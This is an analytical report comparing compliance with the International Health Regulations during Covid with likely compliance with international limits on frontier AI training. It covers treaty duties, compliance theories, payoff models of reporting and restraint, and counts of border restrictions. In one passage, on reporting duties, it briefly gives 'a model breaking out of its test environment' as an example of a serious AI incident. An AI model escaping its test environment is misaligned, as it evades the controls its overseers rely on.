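# What Compliance with International Health Rules During Covid Predicts About Coordinated Limits on Frontier AI

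## The health rules, the AI limits, and how the two can be compared

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding international rules on detecting, reporting and responding to diseases that cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, administers them. They grew out of quarantine agreements that European powers began to negotiate in 1851. WHO's members merged those agreements into one instrument in 1951, gave it its present name in 1969 and rewrote it in 2005, after SARS had shown that rules written for a short list of known diseases were little use against a new one. The 2005 text took effect in June 2007. WHO members become parties without ratifying it unless they object by a deadline.

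In January 2020 the IHR bound 196 states, and within about ten weeks almost all of their governments had to decide how to respond to the same new virus. States usually face tests of a treaty one at a time and years apart, which makes it hard to tell whether a state broke a rule because of its own politics or because of the circumstances. In early 2020 the rules and the emergency were the same for all of them, so differences in conduct must come largely from differences between states, though the virus reached some countries weeks before others.

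States' compliance with international health rules during Covid can help predict how they would behave under an agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No multilateral agreement of that kind exists, so any forecast has to draw on other cases. Its quality depends on how closely the duties in those cases match the duties an AI agreement would impose.

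### What the Regulations require

Article 6 of the IHR requires each state to assess health events on its territory using four questions: whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk of international spread or of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, so a state whose doctors overlook a new disease for a month has not yet broken Article 6. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and a government that WHO asks to verify such a report has 24 hours to reply. WHO generally withholds a state's notification from other governments until it declares an emergency or confirms international spread, which reduces the harm a state risks by reporting early.

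WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under the IHR. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through international spread and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General takes advice from a committee of experts and consults the state where the event is happening, but that state cannot veto the decision. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to governments, mainly on travel and trade. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the PHEIC for Covid on 30 January 2020 and advised against restrictions on travel or trade.

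Article 43 lets a state go further than WHO advises if its measure achieves at least the same level of health protection, is based on scientific principles and the available evidence, and is no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives. If the measure turns travellers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, the state must inform WHO within 48 hours of putting it in place and give the health rationale. It must then review the measure within three months.

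The remaining duty applies all the time. Articles 5 and 13 require every state to build core capacities, meaning the surveillance, laboratory and response abilities needed to detect and contain an outbreak. An annex lists them at each level, from the village clinic, which must be able to notice more illness or death than usual, to the national authority, which must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. States had five years to build these capacities, with a possible two-year extension and, in exceptional cases, two more years. For the original parties, even the longest extension ended in 2016, well before Covid.

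*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes outbreak reporting and border restraint as a bargain in which states report early and others, in return, limit the damage to the reporting state's travel and trade. A government that expects flight bans the day after it reports has a reason to delay, and governments that suspect others of delaying have a reason to close their borders without being asked.

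Nobody enforces the International Health Regulations, which give WHO no power to fine anyone or authorise retaliation. WHO can ask a state to explain its actions, ask it to reconsider, pass the information to other governments and criticise the state in public. States in dispute may negotiate, turn to the Director-General, or go to arbitration if both have agreed to it. The 2024 amendments added an implementation committee, but it is non-punitive under the article that created it.

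### Why a breach is hard to establish

The temporary recommendations are not binding, so a government that suspended flights in early February 2020 went against WHO's advice without necessarily breaking the treaty. Whether it broke the treaty depends on the conditions in Article 43, which require scientific evidence that barely existed at the time. Lee, Grépin and colleagues (2021), in *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern*, call the criteria "somewhat malleable" for this reason. While building a classification of border measures, they considered sorting them into compliant and non-compliant. They dropped the idea partly because they wanted categories that described the measures themselves, and partly because continuing legal disputes over the meaning of compliance made the sorting impossible.

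Confusion about Article 43 began before Covid. In April 2019 fourteen scholars of international law met in Stellenbosch, South Africa, to agree on what the article permits. *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi, Hoffman et al., 2020) attributes the confusion partly to WHO, which had monitored stricter national measures inconsistently since the rules began, and partly to governments that did not know the article well. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, WHO asked governments to justify such measures. Some wrongly replied that theirs were not "health-related" and so fell outside the IHR.

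The paperwork is also not public. A state sends its reasons to WHO, which shares them with other states, and the Regulations don't require WHO or the state to publish them. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* claims that states kept imposing travel restrictions without offering public health justifications. That may well be right about many of them, but outsiders can only look for reasons in public statements and cannot see what a health ministry filed with WHO.

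Eaton and Humphreys (2020) report in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* that on 3 February 2020 Seif Al-Abri, head of disease surveillance at Oman's health ministry, told a government committee on civil aviation that WHO advised against travel restrictions. Half an hour after the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China. He apologised to contacts at WHO and told them the decision was "a question for national governments". Oman departed from the advice, but whether it broke Article 43 depends on the evidence its government relied on, the alternatives it had and whether it reviewed the ban by May. Counting flight bans therefore shows how many countries departed from WHO advice, but only a case-by-case legal inquiry could establish how many breached the article.

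Compliance means doing what a rule requires on time, delay means doing it late, and defection means knowingly not doing it. Distinguishing delay from defection depends on what officials knew, which is often the hardest fact to establish. A ministry that notifies WHO five weeks into an outbreak may have had a slow laboratory, or it may have had the results and withheld them.

The term "border restriction" also needs a definition, because researchers have used it and similar terms for different things. Lee and colleagues found one study that counted only the screening of arriving air passengers as border control, and another that excluded screening from its travel restrictions. They also point out that few if any countries closed their borders completely, regardless of what their leaders announced. In the rest of this report, a border restriction is a measure that prohibits, restricts or delays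 international travel against WHO's advice. Travel warnings and health screening do not count.

### What an AI limit would contain

An AI limit is an agreed restriction on developing frontier AI. Most discussion focuses on training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters from data. Its scale can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, so a treaty can set a numerical limit on it.

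Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers can do it safely. Their treaty would ban training new models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need permission. Its government must report the run to an international technical body before it starts, give that body supervised access to the training code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Below 10²², anyone may train without permission. The ceiling is tight, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100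 existing models had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025.

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the computers are, so the draft also covers chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. States would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Part of the reason for the 16-processor threshold is that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards.

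The draft also restricts research, a measure it acknowledges is controversial. The reason given is that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. After two years at that pace, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model that once needed about nine times as much computation. If research continued, a fixed ceiling would therefore become less and less effective.

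The agreement would be governed by an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Violators would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. No AI limit of this kind is in force, and talks between the United States and China have not produced one.

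Other designs would rely on much weaker enforcement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar ceiling but assumes that China and the NATO members sign, that no signatory can shut down another's chips, and that states comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. Finke chose these assumptions as the pessimistic case. They also come closest to the IHR, which relied only on reputation and the hope that others would reciprocate. The Covid record is therefore better evidence about an agreement of Finke's type than about one with data-centre inspections and sanctions. It cannot be used to estimate how much those additions would help, because all 196 states were under the same unenforceable rules, which leaves no comparison group.

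### Matching the duties

Each of the duties in the IHR has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Duty under the IHR | Time allowed | Nearest duty in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notify WHO of a possible international emergency | 24 hours after assessment | Report monitored training runs before they start; report and halt any forbidden run that comes to light |
| Hold back from border restrictions, or justify them | 48 hours to inform WHO, three months to review | Train nothing above the ceiling |
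| Build core capacities | Five years, at most nine | Find, register and monitor chip clusters, starting within 120 days |

Reporting is the closest match. A government that discovers an outbreak and one that learns of a serious AI incident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, both have bad news that others need but that will hurt the government to share. Reporting a planned training run is a looser fit because a run, unlike an outbreak, is a deliberate project. The report has to arrive beforehand and include code and data that companies treat as secrets. A government might not know what a private company is training, but it could not blame a slow laboratory for failing to recognise its own run, as it could with an outbreak.

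In the second pair, a state refrains from closing a border or from training a more powerful model. Either way, it gives up something it thinks would protect or benefit it, partly for the sake of others. But the differences are large. A border closure is public the day it happens, and a government can reverse it quickly. A training run can be less public, and nobody can recall the finished model once copies are circulating.

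The texts also differ on exceptions. Article 43 lets a state make the first decision to deviate, so it can claim that nearly any border restriction is legal. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the international technical body can grant an exception, and the Council's members can veto it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP without permission would be a breach, and a state could not appeal to scientific principles to justify it. Violations of an AI ceiling would be easier to define than violations of the IHR, though perhaps harder to detect.

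The health advice may also have been wrong, which complicates the comparison. *The adoption of international travel measures*, a descriptive analysis of the first year of Covid, cites evidence reviews suggesting that some measures, such as quarantine combined with testing, may have been warranted if governments applied them early and to everyone. If a government ignored advice it had good reason to doubt, that does not show it would break a rule it believed in. An AI ceiling could raise the same doubt, because a government under commercial pressure will notice that the ceiling is a guess. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they set their ceiling low on purpose.

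The comparison is weakest for the capacities that countries need. Under the IHR, every country needs laboratories and surveillance, because a new disease can start anywhere and the poorest health systems endanger all the others. The hardware for frontier AI is concentrated. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Oversight would fall first on a few rich states with capable agencies. These states lack mature technology for checking how a chip is being used, and money alone will not close that gap quickly.

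### When a finding carries over

Studies of Covid have proposed many drivers, or causes that made a state more or less likely to comply, such as weak laboratories, elections, fear of losing trade and distrust of WHO. A driver carries over if it would affect compliance with AI limits as it affected compliance with the health rules. Whether it does depends on which duty it affected, whether it made compliance more or less likely, and whether the conditions that produced it in 2020 also exist in AI.

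Public fear can affect compliance in both fields but in opposite directions, so the direction of a factor's effect has to be assessed separately from whether the factor is present. Fear of infection is a plausible reason for a government to close its borders against WHO's advice, because frightened voters saw closure as protection. In AI, the limit itself is the protection. Finke cites polls suggesting that the public in the United States and the United Kingdom may support limiting AI development, and if that support came from fear, fear would push governments to keep the agreement.

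Oman's flight ban points to a factor that would probably work in the same direction for AI limits. The official who knew the international rule gave advice, and other people made the decision. The rule called for restraint at the border, and this division of roles pushed Oman away from compliance. Governments would very likely divide responsibility for AI in the same way, with technical specialists in one office and the ministries for defence, trade and industry, which carry more weight in cabinet, in others. One anecdote proves little, but it suggests looking in the larger studies for who inside a government made the decision and whether the people responsible for the treaty took part.

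Weak capacity can explain some delays under the health rules, but it is little help in predicting whether the states that matter most would comply with AI limits. A country might notify WHO late under Article 6 because it has no laboratory able to identify the virus, but neither the United States nor China would miss a giant data centre on its own soil for lack of trained staff.

The number of states also matters. An average across 196 countries mostly reflects countries that will never train a frontier model. Finke expects the United States to lead and China to follow about seven months behind, and Scher and colleagues build their whole agreement around those two. What these two governments did in 2020 deserves more weight for an AI limit than the average of the other 194, even though two cases are far too few for statistical analysis.

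## Theories of why states break agreements

Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about why governments break treaties they chose to sign. Four of their explanations imply different patterns of breaches, so the Covid record can help tell them apart.

### Four explanations

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states rarely violate treaties deliberately. They attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous treaty language, lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. They presume that states tend to comply, because officials follow established rules by habit and governments seldom sign treaties against their own interests. They concede that nobody can prove this statistically.

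Capacity matters most when a treaty requires a state to do something. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but reporting data is harder. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. If this explanation holds for the health rules, poor states should fail most often at building laboratories and reporting outbreaks, and money and training should improve their record. Wealth should not affect whether states keep their borders open, because any government can leave its airports open.

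An AI ceiling is also a duty to refrain, but private companies would do most of the training. Chayes and Chayes point out that many treaties bind governments in order to change what companies do, and that even rich states struggle to make companies comply. International inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, both of which had export controls.

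A second explanation is that most treaties require little of states. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply but doubt that this proves much about cooperation. They imagine a school board member who finds no more mistakes at concerts in a district that cut rehearsals than in other districts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly avoid treaties they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For example, an early American-Soviet agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. If the health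 rules were shallow in this sense, compliance should have been high in minor outbreaks and collapsed once it became burdensome.

The third explanation is a lack of enforcement. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge 100 percent tariffs without a treaty. Under a treaty, either can gain by cheating until the other retaliates by raising tariffs. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut deeper than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the treaty. Breaches should therefore grow with the stakes unless the penalties grow too, and rich states should be as likely as poor ones to commit them.

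Downs and colleagues' best historical case is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced. A lack of shipbuilding capacity explains neither case. Chayes and Chayes reply that sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and seldom used, so treaties cannot rely on them much. The two sides also disagree about the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that it largely formalised cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Both sides may be right, since a country can need help with its statistics and still find the cuts easy.

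Finally, leaders answer to voters, parties and interest groups at home. In a 1998 review, Simmons describes research that links compliance to a country's type of government and to liberal beliefs about law. Domestic pressure can also make a government keep its commitments, and Xinyuan Dai has studied how groups inside a country enforce treaties that have no formal penalties. If domestic politics drove conduct in 2020, breaches should vary with elections and the governing party's ideology, and two countries with the same wealth and the same outbreak should behave differently. Domestic politics can also weaken a government's response to another country's violations. Downs and colleagues cite the finding that it stopped the United States from reacting to Japanese naval violations that American officials knew about.

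More than one of these explanations can apply to a single treaty. States may report outbreaks slowly because their laboratories are weak, and close their borders because they face no penalties, so it makes little sense to look for one cause of non-compliance with the IHR as a whole.

### Coordination and cooperation problems

Enforcement matters for some agreements and hardly at all for others. In a coordination problem, all parties want the same outcome and lack only shared information on how to reach it. Pilots and air traffic controllers, for example, need a common language, and once they know which one it is, nobody gains by using another. In a cooperation problem, each party gains by breaking a rule that all would be better off keeping, so repeating the rule doesn't remove the temptation to break it. For example, each of two countries does better by raising its own tariffs, whatever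 the other does, but both end up poorer if both raise them.

The standard model of a cooperation problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai notes that since the mid-1980s most research on international institutions has used a repeated version of it, in which institutions help by reporting which states complied. Other members can then retaliate against violators, or at least trust them less.

Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, argue that negotiators designed the IHR for a coordination problem when many states faced a cooperation problem at the border. WHO supplies expert advice, as if governments only needed to know what to do. But a government under pressure from frightened voters may gain by closing its border even if it knows the advice. WHO also has to announce how dangerous an outbreak is, which adds to that pressure. Worsnop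 and colleagues find that border restrictions rose after its alarms. They also argue that shallow commitments cannot explain why so many governments acted at particular moments.

### A model of reporting

The reporting duty gives a government a choice that a few lines of algebra can describe. Suppose that a state which reports an outbreak loses R in trade and travel and receives aid worth A. Its payoff is A − R. If it hides the outbreak, outsiders discover it with probability p. The state then loses R anyway and pays a penalty F on top, so its expected payoff is −p(R + F). Reporting is at least as good as hiding when

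A + pF ≥ (1 − p)R.

The left side represents the rewards of honesty, and the right side represents the trade the state can expect to save by keeping quiet. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real outbreak.

| Case | R | A | F | Lowest p at which the state reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Penalty for hiding | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.53 |
| More aid | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
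| Smaller trade loss | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |

In the starting case, a government reports only if it thinks there is at least an 80 percent chance that the news will get out. Three extra units of aid lower that threshold slightly more than five units of penalty, because the state receives the aid whenever it reports but faces the penalty only if it is caught hiding the news. The IHR are meant to reduce the losses from reporting (R) by restraining other countries' border measures, and to raise the chance that the news gets out (p) by letting WHO follow up unofficial reports. They set the penalty (F) at roughly zero.

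Published economic models of outbreak reporting are similar. In the basic model of *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007), a country reports an outbreak if it would lose no more from the resulting sanctions than from the deaths that medical aid would prevent, which is the condition above with p = 0. The paper's example of a high R is Peru, which reported cholera in 1991. Its neighbours immediately banned its food, and Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

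Malani and Laxminarayan add that trading partners often punish a country before it has reported anything, because they suspect an outbreak that it has missed or hidden. In 2005 Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries, which Malani and Laxminarayan class as a sanction ahead of any outbreak. Such suspicion encourages countries to report, because those already losing trade have less left to lose. In the starting case above, if the state loses 4 by staying silent, the lowest p at which it reports falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

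Better diagnostic tests can lead some countries to stop reporting outbreaks. A report based on an accurate test is more alarming, so partners respond with heavier sanctions, and they worry less about countries that report nothing. *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011) finds that informal surveillance, such as monitoring rumours, is less likely to discourage disclosure.

The 2007 paper also proposes a remedy, voluntary WHO audits of a country's real risk of an outbreak. The safest countries would volunteer in order to escape suspicion. Partners would then grow more suspicious of the rest, and the next safest would volunteer too, until only the riskiest refused.

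*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tests part of this theory using meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, which gave countries more reason not to report the disease. The share of countries reporting any cases then fell by about 5 percentage points a year, relative to the earlier trend. From 1996 a new international scheme gave subsidised vaccine to countries that reported an epidemic, and the share rose by about 6 points a year. Measles reporting, which neither policy affected, did not fall and rise in this way. With measles as a comparison, the fall after the Hajj rule looks weaker, but the rise after 1996 remains. WHO improved its reporting methods at the same time, which should have mattered most in the region where meningitis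 is common, but the rise was larger outside that region.

The other study concerns p. Before the 2005 revision, WHO could not publish news of an outbreak until the affected state had confirmed it. *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2023) argues that well-connected states reported anyway, because they could expect help and few travel bans, and that WHO's new power to publish without confirmation mainly changed the incentives of the others. Ge counted WHO's published outbreak notices and found that they increased after the reform for states with weak ties to the United States and its allies, with no similar increase for states with weak ties to China or Russia. The notices cover only outbreaks that a government confirmed, so they measure openness indirectly, but the result fits the model.

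For a government deciding whether to disclose a serious AI incident, R might be lost customers, foreign pressure or exposed secrets. A is probably small for the United States and China, because few others could offer their laboratories much help. Aid worked for meningitis, but it would be the hardest part of the scheme to copy for AI. Disclosure would therefore depend mostly on p and F. Sick travelers carry an outbreak abroad, but an AI model that misbehaves inside a company's own data centre may leave no trace outside it.

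### A model of restraint

A state that has agreed not to train powerful models faces a different choice. Let G be what it gains from a breach that nobody discovers, compared with keeping the agreement. Let q be the chance that others detect the breach in time to respond, and L the loss that detection then causes, compared with getting away with it. The state keeps the limit as long as

G ≤ qL.

Detection has to be timely because a rival that learns of the breach after falling behind can no longer undo the advantage.

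When governments broke the 2020 travel advice, the chance of detection (q) was close to 1 because they announced their flight bans, but the loss from punishment (L) was close to zero because hardly anyone punished them. Even a small gain (G) was therefore enough for a breach.

The model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is the closest published match to this condition. A leading country and a follower six months behind both pause their AI development. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If monitors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0. So G is 0.7 (3.2 minus 2.5), L is 2.2 (3.2 minus 1.0), and monitors must catch about 32 percent of cheating in time to make it unprofitable.

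The required 32 percent chance of detection is low, even though the model's only punishment is a return to racing. If an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted added sanctions worth another 1.1, the required chance would fall to about 21 percent. But these thresholds only deter a government that calculates in this way. If a government broke the agreement anyway, a 32 percent chance of detection would let the breach go unnoticed about two times in three.

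Gan's main finding is that breaches get harder to catch in time as a pause goes on. Computing power in the model keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a cheat needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring that has a 32 percent chance of finding a breach within 12 months has only about a 17 percent chance of finding it within 5.7 months.

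The two countries can buy more monitoring, but neither will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, they can sustain the pause until month 18.9, or until month 25.5 if both also commit to matched safety research that the other can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a benchmark, includes a five-year pause.

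These dates should not be taken as forecasts. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values the model places on survival and strategic control, which determine the payoffs. The model also counts only the money spent on monitoring, although letting a rival's inspectors into data centres could harm a country's security. And it assumes that being overtaken temporarily is a serious loss. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the frozen leader, yet the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first. The finding that inspectors have to get faster if computing power keeps growing depends much less on these choices.

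### What models of AI races add

The best-known model of an AI race is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains it, several teams race to build a transformative AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning and pushes its rivals to cut theirs. The model also includes enmity, or how much each team minds losing to another. A later model, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), gives unsafe developers some chance of exposure, after which they earn nothing. The chance of exposure corresponds to p in the reporting model, and the loss of earnings corresponds to a very large F.

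The models differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know more about each other. In the 2016 model, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The results probably differ because the teams use the information differently. A racing team can use it to judge how much safety it must sacrifice to win, while a team that is holding back needs it to be sure that its rival is holding back too. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give up.

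Whether an AI limit is a cooperation problem at all depends on how dangerous governments think the technology is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race or to pause, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe attached to racing. They vary the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against the value of winning safely, and the size of the gap between the two states. Four situations result:

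- In "safe harmony" the feared cost is so high that both states pause without needing an agreement.
- In "trust" each prefers to pause if the other does, but fears being the only one.
- In "subversion" the leading state pauses and the one behind races, because it sees a chance to overtake.
- In "preemption" both race. This is most common when the two are nearly level.

"Trust" is close to a coordination problem, except that the missing information is about the rival's conduct, which expert advice like WHO's would not supply. What matters is the cost that governments perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. They cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, none of which directly shows what a cabinet would give up. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

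A laboratory experiment offers some support for the "subversion" case. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Individuals in a game are a weak proxy for governments, but the result suggests watching the country in second place for violations.

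*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares AI agreements by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning, and favours verification because it makes a large secret lead harder to build. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) separates verification, which tells a state what others are doing, from enforcement, which makes a state lose more by defecting. In the restraint model, verification raises q and enforcement raises L. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and the consequences bad enough that states do better by complying.

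Gan treats a country as a single decision-maker, as do Roussel and colleagues. Their results don't account for elections, lobbying or disputes between ministries, which are the main causes in the domestic explanation.

### Protective and competitive defection

A government that closed its border against WHO's advice in 2020 took more precautions than the rules called for, whereas a government that broke an AI limit would be accepting more risk, for itself and everyone else, to get ahead. This is the main structural difference between the two cases, and it limits what the border record can predict about compliance with an AI agreement.

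Among the two or three countries that matter most, an AI limit could collapse faster than restraint on border closures did during Covid. A country that suspended flights did not leave its neighbours more exposed to the virus, so they could wait, and those that followed did so out of fear or because closing had become normal. A secret training run, however, makes a rival worse off. In Gan's model, a country that waits while the other advances gets a payoff of 0.6 but can get back to 1.0 by racing, so a single known breach gives the other side a reason to breach as well.

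Almost every state put its own safety first during Covid. That is no evidence that states would risk their safety for an advantage by breaking a limit on AI, because fear of AI is a reason to keep the limit. Compliance with the duty to report outbreaks is better evidence of how states behave when they compete, because a government that hides an outbreak accepts a greater risk of an epidemic to protect its trade.

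The distinction is less clear when a government suspects that its rival is cheating. It may then resume training out of fear and call this self-defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that racing encourages secrecy and that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Fear would then push governments towards a breach, as it did in 2020, but they would fear a rival instead of a virus. Inspections could reduce that fear if they showed that the rival had stopped, whereas inspecting another country's airports could not have reassured a government afraid of the virus in the same way.

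## Border restrictions: counts and statistical studies

Before Covid, governments departed from WHO's travel and trade advice most often in the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic and the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak. About a quarter of them did so each time, compared with all of them in 2020. These figures suggest that most states followed the advice until doing so became frightening, but some of the increase arises because researchers counted different things in each outbreak.

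### Counting the measures

WHO declared H1N1 an international emergency on 26 April 2009 and recommended against any trade or travel restriction. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, counted 47 of 193 member states that imposed one anyway. Of these, 42 banned imports of pigs, pork or other meat, although the virus does not spread through pork. Only six took measures against travellers: Singapore restricted visas for Mexican citizens, while Argentina, China, Cuba, Peru and Vietnam cancelled flights or introduced entry screening that WHO had not called for. The usual figure of 25 percent for 2009 therefore mostly reflects pork bans, and only about 3 percent of member states took measures against travellers.

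WHO declared the Ebola outbreak an international emergency on 8 August 2014 and advised against general travel bans. In *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) found usable information on 187 states, mainly from government, travel and news websites, and emailed embassies where those failed. Of these states, 43 (23.0 percent) barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission. Another 15 demanded a medical certificate, imposed quarantine or excluded citizens of the affected countries, so 31.0 percent in total exceeded or disregarded the advice. That share may be too low, because they collected their data seven months after the declaration, when cases were falling and some governments had already relaxed their rules.

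The Ebola bans varied more by region than by income. Fifteen of the 35 states in WHO's Americas region barred entry, but only one of the 53 in its European region did. The share was 18.2 percent among high-income countries, 17.4 percent among low-income countries and 31.6 percent among lower-middle-income countries. Australia and Canada both barred travellers from the affected countries. This fits the expectation that when states breach a duty to refrain from something, lack of capacity is not the reason.

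The fullest record for Covid is a dataset of 11,431 international travel measures that 237 countries and territories adopted during 2020. Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year*, built it by checking the entries in a WHO database and adding measures it had missed, which make up almost 40 percent of the total. Quarantine accounts for 21.8 percent of the measures, testing for 17.6 percent and flight restrictions for 11.1 percent. Only 3.5 percent were full border closures, which stopped all movement by land, sea or air. Six WHO members had fully closed their borders before 11 March, when WHO first described Covid as a pandemic, and about 56 percent had done so by the end of the year. The dataset relies largely on news reports, probably misses some measures by small territories, and does not show when governments lifted measures.

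Over 60 percent of WHO's members had adopted some travel measure before the PHEIC declaration on 30 January, but this count includes health screening and travel warnings, which WHO's advice allowed. Fewer had imposed border restrictions by then. By 29 February, 125 of the 196 parties to the IHR, or 64 percent, had done so.

| Outbreak and date | Measures counted | States | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
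| H1N1, 2009 | Any trade or travel measure | 47 of 193 | 24% |
| H1N1, 2009 | Measures against travellers only | 6 of 193 | 3% |
| Ebola, March–April 2015 | Entry bans | 43 of 187 | 23% |
| Ebola, March–April 2015 | Entry bans, quarantine and other conditions | 58 of 187 | 31% |
| Covid, before 30 January 2020 | Any travel measure, including screening | Not given | Over 60% of 194 |
| Covid, by 29 February 2020 | Border restrictions | 125 of 196 | 64% |
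| Covid, by the end of March 2020 | Border restrictions | All | 100% |

Before the declaration, Worsnop and colleagues found border restrictions in only 27 states, or 14 percent. Their count leaves out the Schengen countries (European states without routine checks at their shared borders), which stopped issuing visas in China on 29 January. Adding the 26 Schengen members gives 53 states, or 27 percent. The same omission probably explains their statement that over 40 percent of states had no restriction at the end of February. Without the Schengen countries, 99 of 170 states had restrictions by then and 42 percent did not.

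Counting the Schengen countries, about a quarter of the world's governments had acted against WHO's advice before it formally declared an emergency, and within another eight weeks every government had done so. Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties would predict this collapse in compliance. States that had imposed restrictions during H1N1 or Ebola were no more likely than others to do so early in the Covid pandemic.

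### The alarm and the timing

Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, used the Ebola outbreak to argue that the warning in a PHEIC declaration can lead states to ignore the travel advice that comes with it. States were most likely to restrict travel soon after WHO declared the emergency, because the declaration increased the pressure on governments without increasing the consequences of ignoring WHO.

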